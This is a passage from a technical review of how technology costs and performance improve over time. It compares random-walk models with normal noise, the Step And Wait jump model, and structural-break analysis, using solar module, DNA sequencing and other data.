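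Correlated shocks also widen the forecast for solar modules. With θ = 0.63, the standard deviation for 2030 rises from 0.76 to 1.03, and the 95% range widens to between about 2 cents and $1.13. The chance that modules will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 rises to 5%, the figure Farmer and Lafond published.

### The shape of the errors

The tests so far concern the average size of the errors. To see whether the errors also followed a Student t distribution, Farmer and Lafond pooled all the horizons and rescaled each error by the formula. They measured the distance between the cumulative curve of the rescaled errors and that of the Student t in three ways: the sum of the absolute differences, the sum of the squared differences, and the largest difference. They repeated these measurements on 10,000 simulated data sets. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets that were further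 from the Student t than the real data.

| Measure of distance | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Sum of squared differences | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| Largest difference | 0.011 | 0.20 |

When the autocorrelation parameter θ is set to 0.63, the observed errors are typical of those that normal shocks would produce. They are not typical when θ is 0.25, and the fit is even worse when the shocks are independent. The result at 0.63 is the best evidence for near-normal noise, because a single model with one shared parameter reproduces the errors of 53 very different technologies.

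The p-values somewhat overstate the support for the model, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the size of these same errors. That value is also much higher than the average of 0.27 that they obtained from the individual series. They suggest that θ probably differs between technologies and that short records give poor estimates of it, which could explain the gap. But the higher value may also reflect something other than moving-average noise. Lafond and colleagues write that they added this noise partly to "increase theoretical forecast errors so that they match the empirical forecast errors". Anything that enlarges the real errors, including an occasional change in drift, would raise the fitted θ. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their data contain clear structural breaks, which they did not model separately.

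The test is also not very sensitive to the distribution of yearly jumps, because only 684 of the 6,391 forecasts are for one year ahead. Errors in the others combine several shocks, and sums tend to look more normal than the shocks themselves. At horizons of one and two years, the actual errors were visibly larger than the model with θ = 0.63 implies, and at one year they were at the very edge of the range that chance could explain. In a separate simulation, Farmer and Lafond found that heavy-tailed shocks raise errors mostly at short horizons. They concluded that there was little evidence for heavy tails. The model underestimates the one-year errors only slightly, but heavy tails would show up at that horizon.

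At long horizons, costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast. For horizons of up to 11 years, this bias was small enough to be due to chance. Beyond that, there was some evidence that the bias was real, though it came from fewer technologies. If unexpected leaps had dominated the errors at those horizons, costs would have tended to fall more than forecast.

### Whether production explains the noise

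Some of what looks like noise under Moore's law might come from changes in production. If Wright's law is right, a surge in production should bring a large fall in cost, which an analyst who knew about the surge would expect. Lafond and colleagues tested this on 51 of the same 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown.

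They wrote Wright's law as yearly changes, so that each log change in cost equals a constant times that year's log change in cumulative production, plus a shock. They then repeated the hindcasts with five-year windows, using the true future production each time. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, the error variance is again K²(τ + τ²/m), where K is now the volatility that production leaves unexplained. For most products, this volatility was close to the original.

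| Technology | Volatility under Moore's law | Volatility under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Transistors | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| DRAM | 0.383 | 0.380 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.314 | 0.364 |
| Titanium sponge | 0.099 | 0.075 |
| Milk | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Growth in production accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in yearly price changes for solar modules. For hard disks, Wright's law fits worse than a constant drift. Titanium sponge, the porous raw form of the metal, is one of the few products for which accounting for production improves the fit much.

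Production explains little of the jumps in cost because cumulative production grows smoothly. A factory that doubles its output for a year adds only modestly to everything the industry has ever made. For DRAM, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.253 for production but only 0.133 for cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate rule for this smoothing, which predicts 0.139 for cumulative production. Since cumulative production hardly ever jumps, it cannot explain why costs do, and most of a large yearly change in cost is still a shock under Wright's law.

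Lafond and colleagues also found forecast errors compatible with normal shocks, but with much less carry-over. They used a value of 0.19, the average over the individual products, and the errors stayed within the range of their simulations. The value that best matched the errors was about 0.4, but it changed with the window and the maximum horizon, which they took as a sign that the process was not quite constant or the model was not quite right. The studies therefore agree on the general form of the noise but not on how strongly it carries over. This difference affects how often runs of rapid progress should occur, since over long periods a carry-over of 0.19 widens the spread of outcomes by 17% compared with no carry-over, and one of 0.63 widens it by 38%.

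The 51 products are not an independent confirmation, as nearly all the data are the same.

### The record since then

New data are a better test than a second analysis of old data. The solar forecast made from 2013 implies a central price of about 30 cents per watt in 2023, with a 95% range from 7 cents to $1.25 when θ is 0.63. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical module cost of 26 cents for that year, in 2020 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, this is a little over 20% below the central forecast, or less than half a standard deviation. The trend evidently continued, but the range was so wide that almost any plausible price would have fallen inside it, so the result is weak evidence about the tails.

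The same researchers and their colleagues have kept to this approach. Lafond reviewed their decade of work on time series models for performance curves in a paper he revised in December 2025. In November 2026, Baumgärtner and Farmer still used the 2015 error formula to forecast solar and wind costs. They report that renewable costs have so far typically fallen within the formula's 95% forecast ranges.

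They also compared their forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate and inform the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The scenarios covered a much narrower range of costs than the forecasts did. For solar investment costs in 2040, no model produced a cost below the 15th percentile of the forecast distribution. Ordinary noise can therefore produce much faster progress than energy planners usually consider, even without heavy tails or breaks in the trend.

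Baumgärtner and Farmer also studied how countries differ in the non-module costs of solar installations, such as labour, permits and other equipment. They again assume normally distributed shocks, but these shocks fade. About 85% of a country's deviation from the world average remains after one year and 44% after five. They suggest that countries learn from each other. If one country's installation costs drop suddenly relative to the rest of the world, part of that drop is therefore likely to be temporary, while a shock to the world price of modules lasts.

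Heavy tails do appear in one check that Baumgärtner and Farmer ran on their data, which compared each country's reported cost of electricity with the cost implied by its components. The components explained about 99% of the variation, and the small remaining discrepancies had a heavy-tailed distribution, which Baumgärtner and Farmer attribute to errors in the data. That is reasonable, because accurate figures should very nearly agree, and a large discrepancy usually means that one of them is wrong. But a technology's cost can change from one year to the next, so an extreme yearly change may be either an error or a real jump.

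## The view that progress comes in irregular steps

Other researchers think a technology's performance normally stands still and then leaps. Marketing researchers, who have done much of the work behind this view, reached it by testing S-curve theory. According to that theory, performance improves slowly while engineers master a new technology, faster once they have solved the first problems and attracted money, and slowly again as the technology nears its limits or firms invest elsewhere.

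Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested this theory in 2005 on 14 technologies from four markets. According to *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026), the performance paths looked like steps separated by intervals of limited improvement, not like a single S-curve. The distinction matters to a firm whose technology stalls, because the plateau may be the end of an S-curve or just a pause. In a later working paper, Sood and Tellis describe gas-discharge lamps, which stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then regained the lead after almost 20 years with a large improvement.

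### The Step And Wait model

In 2012, Sood and Tellis turned this finding into a forecasting model with the statisticians Gareth James and Ji Zhu. In the model, a step is any improvement, however small, in the best performance of any product on sale, and a wait is the time between two steps, during which performance stays constant. The size of a step is the change in the logarithm of performance.

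The size of a step, J, and the length of a wait, T, each follow a gamma distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities, which can be strongly skewed or almost normal:

J ~ Gamma(M, a·g)

T ~ Gamma(L, b·h)

The first number in each bracket sets the shape of the distribution and the second its scale, and the average is their product. M and L are the same for all technologies. The factors a and b belong to one technology and reflect its typical step and wait. The factors g and h vary with the technology's circumstances:

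g = exp(c₁Y₁ + c₂Y₂ + …)

Each Y is a covariate, a measured circumstance that may affect progress, and each c is the estimated effect of its covariate. The formula for h has the same form. The main covariates are the year the technology was introduced, its order of entry into the market, the number of competing technologies, the number of earlier steps and the average earlier wait. In the model, a long wait can also affect the size of the next step, and a large step can affect the length of the next wait.

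Most technologies have too few steps to give reliable estimates on their own. Sood and colleagues therefore treat 1/a as a random draw from a gamma distribution shared by all technologies, with shape α and scale β, and do the same for 1/b. They choose the parameters that give the observed steps and waits the highest probability. They show in the online appendix that this calculation splits into one part for steps and another for waits, so they can fit each separately.

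The forecast for a technology then combines its own record with everyone else's. If g is 1 throughout, the expected next step after n steps with an average size of J̄ is

[M·n·J̄ + (α−1)·J₀] / [M·n + α−1],

where J₀ is the average step over all technologies. For example, if M were 1 and α were 4, a technology with three past steps would get half its forecast from its own record, and one with twelve would get 80%. A brand-new technology has no record, so its forecast is J₀, adjusted for its circumstances.

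Pooling technologies with different typical steps also makes the tail much heavier. Within one technology, the chance of a very large step falls off roughly exponentially with its size. If M and g are both 1, the chance that a step in the pooled data exceeds x is (1+βx)^(−α), which is a power law for large x. An analyst who pooled the steps of all 25 technologies could therefore find a heavy tail that no single technology has.

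### How well the model forecasts

Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of each technology's data, 2005 to 2009, and forecast them from the earlier years. They compared Step And Wait with eight other methods. One was an exponential curve, the form of Moore's law and of Kryder's law, its faster equivalent for hard disks. Three were S-curves (logistic, Bass and Gompertz), and two, Gupta and Tobit II, also had irregular steps. The last two were a regression on year-to-year changes and a forecast of no change. The table gives the median error across the 25 technologies in units of log performance. An error of 0.20 is a miss of about 22%.

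| Model | Without covariates | With covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | |
| Gupta | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Regression on changes | | 0.55 |

Sood and colleagues started each rival curve from the last observed value, which generally improved its forecasts. An exponential curve that starts there gives nearly the same central forecast as a random walk with drift, so the comparison is close to a direct test of the two views. Without covariates, the exponential curve had the largest error.

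The forecast of no change came second, however, and Step And Wait seems to have done well mainly because it often predicted no change too. With covariates, it had the lowest error for ten technologies, and for five of these (arc-discharge lamps, optical discs, copper cable, galvanic cells and flow cells) the error was zero to two decimal places. Performance in those five almost certainly stayed flat for five years, in which case the forecast of no change was just as accurate.

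The model did much worse when performance jumped. Its average error was 1.39 for both LEDs and laser printers and 1.61 for magneto-optical discs, so it was off by a factor of four or five. Large errors like these have little effect on a median, but they do raise the mean. The mean of the published errors, with covariates, is 0.41 for both Step And Wait and the logistic curve, and 0.42 for the exponential. The results are good evidence that performance often stays flat, but they don't show that the model can predict jumps.

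Fibre optics is another reason for caution. Dividing the model's average step by its average wait gives a long-run growth rate of 1.16 a year in logarithms, but an exponential curve fitted to the same data gives 0.44. At the higher rate, transmission speed would more than triple every year.

### Competitors, entry order and long waits

If a covariate has coefficient c, each one-unit increase in it multiplies the expected step or wait by exp(c). The t-values in brackets are the estimates divided by their standard errors, and values beyond about ±2 are conventionally significant.

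| Covariate | Effect on step | Effect on wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 0.19 (39.7) | −0.12 (−247.3) |
| Order of entry | −0.31 (−8.0) | −0.05 (−1.3) |
| Competing technologies | −0.11 (−3.0) | 0.42 (12.4) |
| Earlier steps | −0.01 (−1.3) | −0.06 (−6.4) |
| Average earlier wait | 0.08 (3.4) | −0.003 (−0.1) |

Competition might speed up progress by spurring rivals on, or slow it down by dividing a limited supply of money and researchers. The estimates suggest that it slows progress. If Sood and colleagues used a simple count of competing technologies, each additional one makes the expected step about 10% smaller and the expected wait about 52% longer. Together, these changes would slow the average rate of improvement by roughly 40%, a surprisingly large effect.

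Technologies that entered a market later took smaller steps, and those with many earlier steps had shorter waits between steps. The estimates do not reliably show that the first group had shorter waits or that the second took smaller steps, although Sood and colleagues state both in their summary.

After adjusting for the other covariates, technologies with long earlier waits had larger steps, as one would expect if improvements build up until someone releases them together. In the raw estimates, however, long waits went with small steps (correlation −0.32). Incandescent lamps had a wait of almost 20 years and an average step of 0.11, while fibre optics had a wait of less than two years and an average step of 2.19, a ninefold improvement.

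The online appendix plots the estimated steps and waits against calendar time, and shows steps growing larger and waits shorter. The seven technologies that date from before 1950 have an average step of 0.29 and an average wait of 8.2 years, compared with 0.91 and 4.7 years for the eighteen later ones. Sood and colleagues conclude that technology is improving faster and faster. But the older technologies include three kinds of lamp, while all the data-transfer technologies are recent. Within computer memory, monitors and batteries, the newest technology improved no faster than the oldest. The trend may therefore mostly reflect which markets the newer technologies belong to. The t-value of −247 doesn't rule this out, because the 25 technologies have only one year of introduction each and the standard error is probably far too small.

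### Random jumps at random times

Step And Wait belongs to a broad class of models in which a technology's log performance is its starting value plus all the jumps so far:

y(t) = y(0) + J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of jumps that have arrived by time t. If successive waits and jumps are independent draws from fixed distributions, this is a renewal-reward process. In the simplest version, the compound Poisson process, jumps arrive at a constant average rate of λ a year, regardless of how long ago the last one came.

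The average yearly change is then λ times the average jump, and its variance is λE[J²], where E stands for the average. Excess kurtosis is a measure of tail weight that is zero for a normal distribution. For yearly changes it equals

E[J⁴] / (λ·E[J²]²),

so it doubles when jumps become half as frequent.

Suppose the logarithm of performance rises by an average of 0.10 a year in each of three technologies, with jump sizes drawn from an exponential distribution. The first has many small jumps every year, while the third averages one large jump per decade.

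| | 100 jumps a year | 1 jump a year | 1 jump a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average jump | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Years with no change | almost none | 37% | 90% |
| Volatility | 0.014 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Excess kurtosis | 0.06 | 6 | 60 |
| Chance of a year 3 standard deviations above average | 1 in 350 | 1 in 51 | 1 in 41 |
| Chance of a year 5 standard deviations above average | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 405 | 1 in 97 |

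With a hundred jumps a year, the yearly changes look like normal noise around a steady trend, though the upper tail is somewhat heavier than normal. With one jump a decade, nine years in ten are flat and the tail is very heavy. Apart from scale, the jumps have the same thin-tailed distribution in all three cases, so rarity alone is enough to make yearly changes heavy-tailed. If the jumps also varied as widely as patent values, the tail would be heavier still.

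A compound Poisson process is a random walk with drift whose shocks are not normal, because each year's change is independent of the last and has a permanent effect. The growth of forecast errors that Farmer and Lafond measured therefore fits both views equally well. Jumps are also harder to detect over long horizons. For the technology with one jump a decade, the total change over a century has an excess kurtosis of only 0.6.

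The two views imply different changes in single years. If shocks are normally distributed, with solar's drift and volatility, costs would rise in about one year in four and would never stay exactly the same. If costs instead fall in irregular steps, they may stay the same in most years and never rise.

### Why some designs improve in leaps

How a technology is built may affect whether it improves smoothly or in steps. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a product as a set of components, each with its own cost. At each attempt, an inventor picks a component and draws random new costs for it and for the components that depend on it. The inventor keeps the new costs only if their total is lower than before.

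If a technology has one component and each attempt draws a new cost uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that an attempt succeeds equals the current cost. About half of attempts succeed at a cost of 0.5, compared with one in a hundred at 0.01. Each success halves the cost on average, whatever the current cost. On a logarithmic scale, the average step therefore stays the same size while the waits between steps grow.

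Other components can smooth out these leaps. If ten components cost the same, halving the cost of one lowers the total by only 5%. But if one component accounts for most of the cost and rarely improves, progress stalls until it does. In simulations by McNerney and colleagues, total cost fell fairly steadily when four components tied as the slowest to improve, but followed what they call a random staircase when a single component was much slower than the rest.

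On this view, normally distributed noise could describe some technologies well, and irregular steps could describe others well. But total cost in the model can never rise, so the model can't explain the cost increases in real data.

### Evidence from larger collections

M'Hamdi and Jeong looked for steps in 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. They studied 29 capabilities in detail, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year, they took the level that only the best 1% of new products reached, and defined the frontier as the highest such level so far. They counted a rise of more than about 26% as a substantial advance. Of 63 episodes of advance, 49 (78%) lasted a single observed year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first gain accounted for an average of 79% of the total improvement.

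These figures are weaker evidence for steps than they seem, because rare events mostly occur alone even when they are random. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, substantial advances came in 11% of the yearly observations. If each year had an independent 11% chance of a substantial advance, 89% of episodes would last one year. The advances in the smaller set were, if anything, more clustered than that. The 79% figure is high partly because every window starts with a large gain by definition. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that their way of measuring the frontier creates steps, and that a real test would need a comparison with smooth progress.

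Advances were also hard to predict. M'Hamdi and Jeong gave a forecasting model twenty extra indicators, such as the number of manufacturers and the movement of typical products, and its forecasts were worse than those based on the frontier's history alone.

Jumps may not arrive at a constant rate either. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, from superconductors to Formula 1 racing, although about 85% of the attempts came from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. They found that the longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the next one was likely to take. In a compound Poisson process, the expected wait doesn't depend on how long ago the last jump happened. Yin and Wang explain the pattern with a mix of radical new solutions and small refinements, where each success makes more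 refinements possible. They measured waits in attempts, so the waits in years could still shorten if people try more often. They also counted records without studying their size, so their results don't show how heavy the tail of jump sizes is.

Many small steps appear when every improvement is recorded. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) examines public challenges, including a contest to train a language model in the shortest time. In that contest, the median record improved on the previous one by 1.2%, while a new rule for updating the model's weights helped cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. In another challenge, one step on the second day gained 159%. A yearly series would merge or miss many of the small steps, so flat stretches between large steps may partly be unrecorded progress. Sood and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that firms announce every improvement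 and that nothing improves between announcements.

Gaps in the data can also create apparent leaps, including in the MIT series. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) raises this problem and argues that no known results demonstrate statistically reliable discontinuities in performance. This objection applies less to the series from Sood and colleagues, which have far fewer gaps.

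### Best products and average costs

The two views also rest on different measurements. Sood and colleagues tracked the best product on sale, which often goes years without improving and whose figure can't fall unless the product is withdrawn. The Santa Fe series mostly contain industry averages, which can rise and rarely repeat exactly.

Keeping only the best figure so far would create flat years even in a random walk with normal shocks. With solar's drift and volatility, a series of record-low costs would be flat in 36% of years in the long run. With primary aluminium's slower and relatively noisier progress, it would be flat in 69%. The median technology in Sood and colleagues' estimates goes 4.5 years between steps, so about 78% of its years are flat. Keeping only the best figure could therefore account for nearly half of the flat years if the underlying noise resembled solar's, and most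 of them if it resembled aluminium's. These shares are probably too high, because much of the noise in costs comes from things like material prices and profit margins, which don't affect a product's resolution or speed.

Averaging has the opposite effect and can hide real steps. Suppose an industry has twenty equally large manufacturers, and each improves its product in one large jump a decade, as in the last column of the table above. If the manufacturers jump independently, their average log performance changes about twice a year, in steps a twentieth as large. The average is flat in 14% of years, compared with 90% for a single manufacturer, and the excess kurtosis of yearly changes falls from 60 to 3. The chance that a year's improvement is at least five standard deviations above the mean falls from 1 in 97 to about 1 in 900.

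Together, these two effects could explain most of the disagreement over flat years and a good part of the disagreement over tails, but probably not all of it. Even in an average over twenty manufacturers, a five-standard-deviation year is thousands of times more likely than under a normal distribution. Averaging also smooths much less when all manufacturers adopt the same invention at once.

M'Hamdi and Jeong's data allow a partial check, because they cover typical products as well as the best ones. If the standstills came only from tracking the best product, typical products should have kept improving while the frontier was flat. In programmable chips, the typical number of logic cells among the lower three-quarters of products fell by an average of 36% a year in the nine years without a frontier advance. Across the 29 capabilities, the median change in the typical product during such years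 was zero. These figures are based on catalogue entries rather than sales, but they suggest that some of the standstills were real.

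## The view that large jumps are structural breaks

On the third reading, a very large change marks the point where one process ended and another began, perhaps because manufacturers adopted a new method or a shortage of materials ended. The old drift and volatility are then a poor guide to later years, and a forecaster should give little weight to data from before the break. If the change was instead an extreme draw from a process that is still running, the forecaster should keep the whole record.

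### Level shifts and changes of drift

A structural break can change the level of a series once or change its drift. In a random walk, a level shift of size s adds one term to the equation:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t) + s·D(t),

where D(t) is 1 in the year of the shift and 0 in all others. A change of drift replaces μ with a new value from that year on. The table gives the log changes for a technology with a drift of −0.10 and no other noise.

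| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme shock of −0.60 | −0.10 | −0.70 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Level shift of −0.60 | −0.10 | −0.70 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Drift changes to −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

By year 5 the cost is the same in all three rows. Over the next ten years it falls by 63% in the first two and by 92% in the third.

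The first two rows are identical, so no statistical test can separate them. Every shock in a random walk is permanent, so every shock is a level shift. The data only contain the sum s + n(t), and an analyst can only test whether that sum is too large for the distribution assumed for n(t). For solar modules in 2012, it was clearly too large under normal shocks, but much less clearly so under a Student t. An analyst who calls such a change a level shift has therefore already assumed that ordinary shocks have thin tails.

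Evidence from outside the series, such as the date when factories changed their equipment, can help identify a structural break. But explanations are easy to find afterwards. Farmer and Lafond remark that every technology has its own story about why costs rose or fell in a given year, and there are such stories for small changes as well as large ones.

### How a broken trend can pass for a random walk

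Level shifts are easier to identify if ordinary shocks fade, because costs then return to a fixed trend line after most disturbances and a lasting fall stands out. Knowing whether a technology's shocks fade or persist would help, but structural breaks make the tests for this less reliable.

Econometricians say that a random walk has a "unit root" because last year's value enters this year's with a coefficient of exactly one. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that standard tests cannot reject a unit root when the data really fluctuate around a fixed trend with one break, even if the series is infinitely long.

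An analyst who ignores a break can mistake independent deviations from a trend for a random walk. Suppose a cost varies around a fixed trend for 40 years, with independent yearly deviations of about 0.05, and falls permanently by 0.60 halfway through. A single straight line fitted to all the data is too steep for either half. Relative to that line, costs start low, rise well above it, drop far below it at the break and rise again. The correlation between one year's deviation from the line and the next is about 0.7, which is typical of a true random walk of that length. Allowing for the fall brings the correlation close to zero.

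Perron tested whether 14 long American economic series collected by Nelson and Plosser were random walks, using tests that allow for a break. When he allowed a level shift at the crash of 1929, he rejected the random walk for 11 of them. For quarterly national output after the war, he allowed a change of slope at the oil price shock of 1973 and again rejected the random walk. He concluded that most economic shocks fade and that only these two had lasting effects.

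He acknowledged that his conclusion depends on treating the two events as coming from outside the ordinary process. Zivot and Andrews objected to this assumption in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*. An analyst who picks 1929 because the data fall sharply there has used the data to choose the date, and a fair test has to allow for that. A similar disagreement arises over technology, where a huge fall in cost could be an event outside the usual process or an extremely rare outcome of it.

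Perron's result also weakens one argument for the random walk. Farmer and Lafond preferred it to a fixed trend mainly because it forecast better, but a random walk could also forecast better if costs followed fixed trends with occasional breaks. Technologies would then have many small shocks that fade and a few large ones that last. Their pooled yearly changes would look heavy-tailed even though no single heavy-tailed distribution produced them.

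### Searching for breaks at unknown dates

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding breaks without choosing the dates in advance. Casini and Perron (2018) explain it in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. For yearly log changes, the analyst splits the record into segments, each with its own average, and chooses the split that gives the smallest sum of squared deviations from those averages.

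Trying every combination of dates soon becomes impractical, but a record of 33 changes has at most 33 × 34/2 = 561 distinct segments. A computer can calculate the squared deviations once for each segment and then find the best combination by dynamic programming, which builds the solution for a long record from the solutions for shorter ones.

More breaks always fit better, so the analyst also needs a rule for when to stop. One approach tests for an additional break within each existing segment and stops when none is significant. Another uses an information criterion, which adds a penalty for each free parameter:

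AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

Here k is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the model. The best model has the lowest score. A change of drift adds two parameters, the date and the new drift. With 33 yearly changes, this adds 2 × log 33 = 7.0 to the BIC penalty. The improvement in fit is roughly the square of the drift change measured in standard errors, so the change must be at least about 2.6 standard errors to lower the BIC. Under AIC, two standard errors are enough.

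In simulations that Casini and Perron cite, the sequential tests estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did, but they can stop too early. A test for a single break is poor at detecting a spell of fast progress between two periods of slow progress, because wherever it divides the record, the two sides have similar averages. Casini and Perron recommend first testing the hypothesis of no breaks against the alternative of one or more, up to a maximum such as five.

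The method has other limits when applied to technology costs. It requires a minimum segment length, so it can't isolate a one-year jump in a series of log changes. It also assumes that the errors have no unit root, so it can't be used on cost levels that follow a random walk. Analysts can instead use log changes, or later tests by Perron and Yabu or by Harvey and colleagues, which are valid whether shocks are permanent or temporary. A larger break can be dated more precisely, but a longer record doesn't improve the date, because only the years near the break help to locate it.

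### How long a change of drift takes to show

Suppose an analyst knows the old drift exactly and observes n yearly changes after a possible break. Their average estimates the new drift with a standard error of K/√n. The difference in drift, Δμ, equals two standard errors when

Δμ = 2K/√n, so n = (2K/Δμ)².

With solar's volatility of 0.15 and a change in drift of 0.05, this takes (0.30/0.05)² = 36 years. By then the cost differs from the old trend by 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 in logarithms, or a factor of six.

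Even 36 years is optimistic, because the estimate then has only an even chance of exceeding two standard errors. An 80% chance takes about 73 years. An analyst who doesn't know the date of the break must search for it, which raises the usual threshold to roughly three standard errors and the time needed for an even chance to 81 years. Positive carry-over between shocks lengthens these times further.

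The old drift is also an estimate. If it comes from m earlier years, the standard error of the difference is K√(1/n + 1/m), and the condition becomes

1/n = (Δμ/2K)² − 1/m.

With m = 33, the right-hand side is negative because 1/36 is smaller than 1/33. The old drift would then be too uncertain for any amount of later data to bring the expected difference to two standard errors.

The wait is much shorter for technologies that progress fast relative to the noise in their progress. The next table applies the simple formula to a halving of the drift, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates.

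| Technology | Years to reach two standard errors | Yearly changes on record |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 4 | 37 |
| Hard disk drives | 5 | 19 |
| DRAM | 11 | 36 |
| Milk | 16 | 78 |
| Solar modules | 36 | 33 |
| Primary aluminium | 256 | 39 |

A serious slowdown in transistor improvement would be visible within a few years, but aluminium's drift could have changed several times without anyone ever detecting it. Finding no significant breaks in a slow, noisy series is therefore almost no evidence that its drift was constant.

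### DNA sequencing before and after 2008

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of DNA sequencing at the centres it funds since 2001. Its figures through October 2007 cover Sanger sequencing, which reads fragments of 500 to 600 bases (the letters of the genetic code). Those from January 2008 cover second-generation machines, which read huge numbers of much shorter fragments in parallel. This is one of the best cases for studying a structural break because the date of the change in method is known.

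*The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio) gives the full table of costs per human-sized genome, starting at $95.3 million in September 2001.

| Period | Cost at end | Average yearly log change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $7,147,571 | −0.43 |
| October 2007 to October 2008 | $342,502 | −3.04 |
| October 2008 to October 2011 | $7,743 | −1.26 |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $562 | −0.25 |

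These figures are in current dollars, as Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) notes. Adjusting for inflation would make each yearly fall only about 0.02 larger.

Before the change of method, sequencing looked like a technology with a steady trend and ordinary noise. Its cost fell every year, with a volatility of about 0.18. Then the cost fell by a factor of 21 in one year. This seven-year jump was 14 standard deviations larger than expected, so normal noise with the earlier volatility cannot explain it.

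The 2008 fall hardly stands out when measured against the whole record. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83 from the twelve yearly changes up to 2013, which puts the fall only about 2.7 standard deviations from the average. The fall is one of those twelve changes, so it raised the volatility used to judge it. In any set of twelve numbers, none can be more than 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

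The size of the jump also depends on how much sequencing NHGRI assumes a genome requires. The raw cost of reading a million bases fell by a factor of 104 that year, a jump of nearly eleven years. But the new machines read shorter fragments, which are harder to assemble, so NHGRI assumed that the machines had to read each base 30 times on average instead of six. This fivefold increase in work cancelled part of the saving.

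In quarterly figures, the jump looks less like a single leap. The cost per genome fell by 57%, 56%, 44% and 54% in four successive quarters, and then by about a third in each of the next six. Before 2008 it had fallen by an average of 10% a quarter, and never by as much as 30%. Ten such large falls in a row would be extremely unlikely if each were an independent draw, even from a heavy-tailed distribution, but would be expected if the drift had changed.

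NHGRI's accounting may have made the start of this period look more abrupt. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain that the institute often collected figures on new machines before they entered production, but left those figures out of the cost curve until 2008. It then switched the curve from Sanger sequencing to the new machines, although it was still collecting Sanger production data in 2009. The average cost across both methods would probably have fallen more gradually.

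The twelve yearly changes from 2001 to 2013 allow a rough comparison of the three readings, using BIC.

| Model | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One drift, normal shocks | 2 | 34 |
| One drift, Student t shocks (3 degrees of freedom) | 2 | 30 |
| One drift, normal shocks, one-off fall in 2008 | 4 | 24 |
| As above, with a faster drift from 2008 to 2011 | 6 | 11 |

Heavy tails improve the fit only slightly, because they make large falls more common without making them more likely to occur together. The model with a temporarily faster drift fits best despite its four extra parameters. The comparison favors this break model, since its dates come from the same data, and twelve observations are very few for six parameters. Still, the difference in fit is large, and the break's starting date coincides with a documented change of method.

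The rapid progress did not last. From 2011, costs fell more slowly on average than they had before 2008, though the later changes are so noisy that the two rates could be the same. The new method was therefore more like a level shift spread over four years than a permanent change of drift. By October 2011, sequencing a genome cost about 160 times less than it would have on the old trend.

Another large fall, of 78%, followed in the year to October 2015, when sequencing centres began using a faster system, Illumina's X Ten. It was a fifteen-year jump measured against the average since October 2011, but a two-year jump measured against the average since 2001. An analyst must therefore decide whether there was a break in 2011 before stating the size of the 2015 jump.

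The table also probably contains an error. It lists the cost of a genome as $4,046 in May 2016, compared with $1,245 the previous October and $1,363 that August. The cost per million bases for May implies about $1,170 per genome. Taken at face value, the entry would add a large increase in cost and a similarly large drop to the record.

### Faster-than-exponential trends in information technology

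Few researchers have run formal break tests on technology series. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, ran them on six measures that Koh and Magee had compiled: storage density, bandwidth and computing speed, each measured both in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Unlike most of the cost data, they follow a function through successive technologies, such as computing from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

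The team first fitted a family of curves that includes exponential growth as a special case:

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ),

where y is performance and α and β set the curve's position and speed. As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by 0.69|λ| years every year. For example, if λ is −0.1 and performance now doubles every seven years, the doubling time reaches zero in about a century. This is physically impossible, so such a trend must eventually end. In all six series λ was significantly below zero, and the team rejected a constant rate of improvement.

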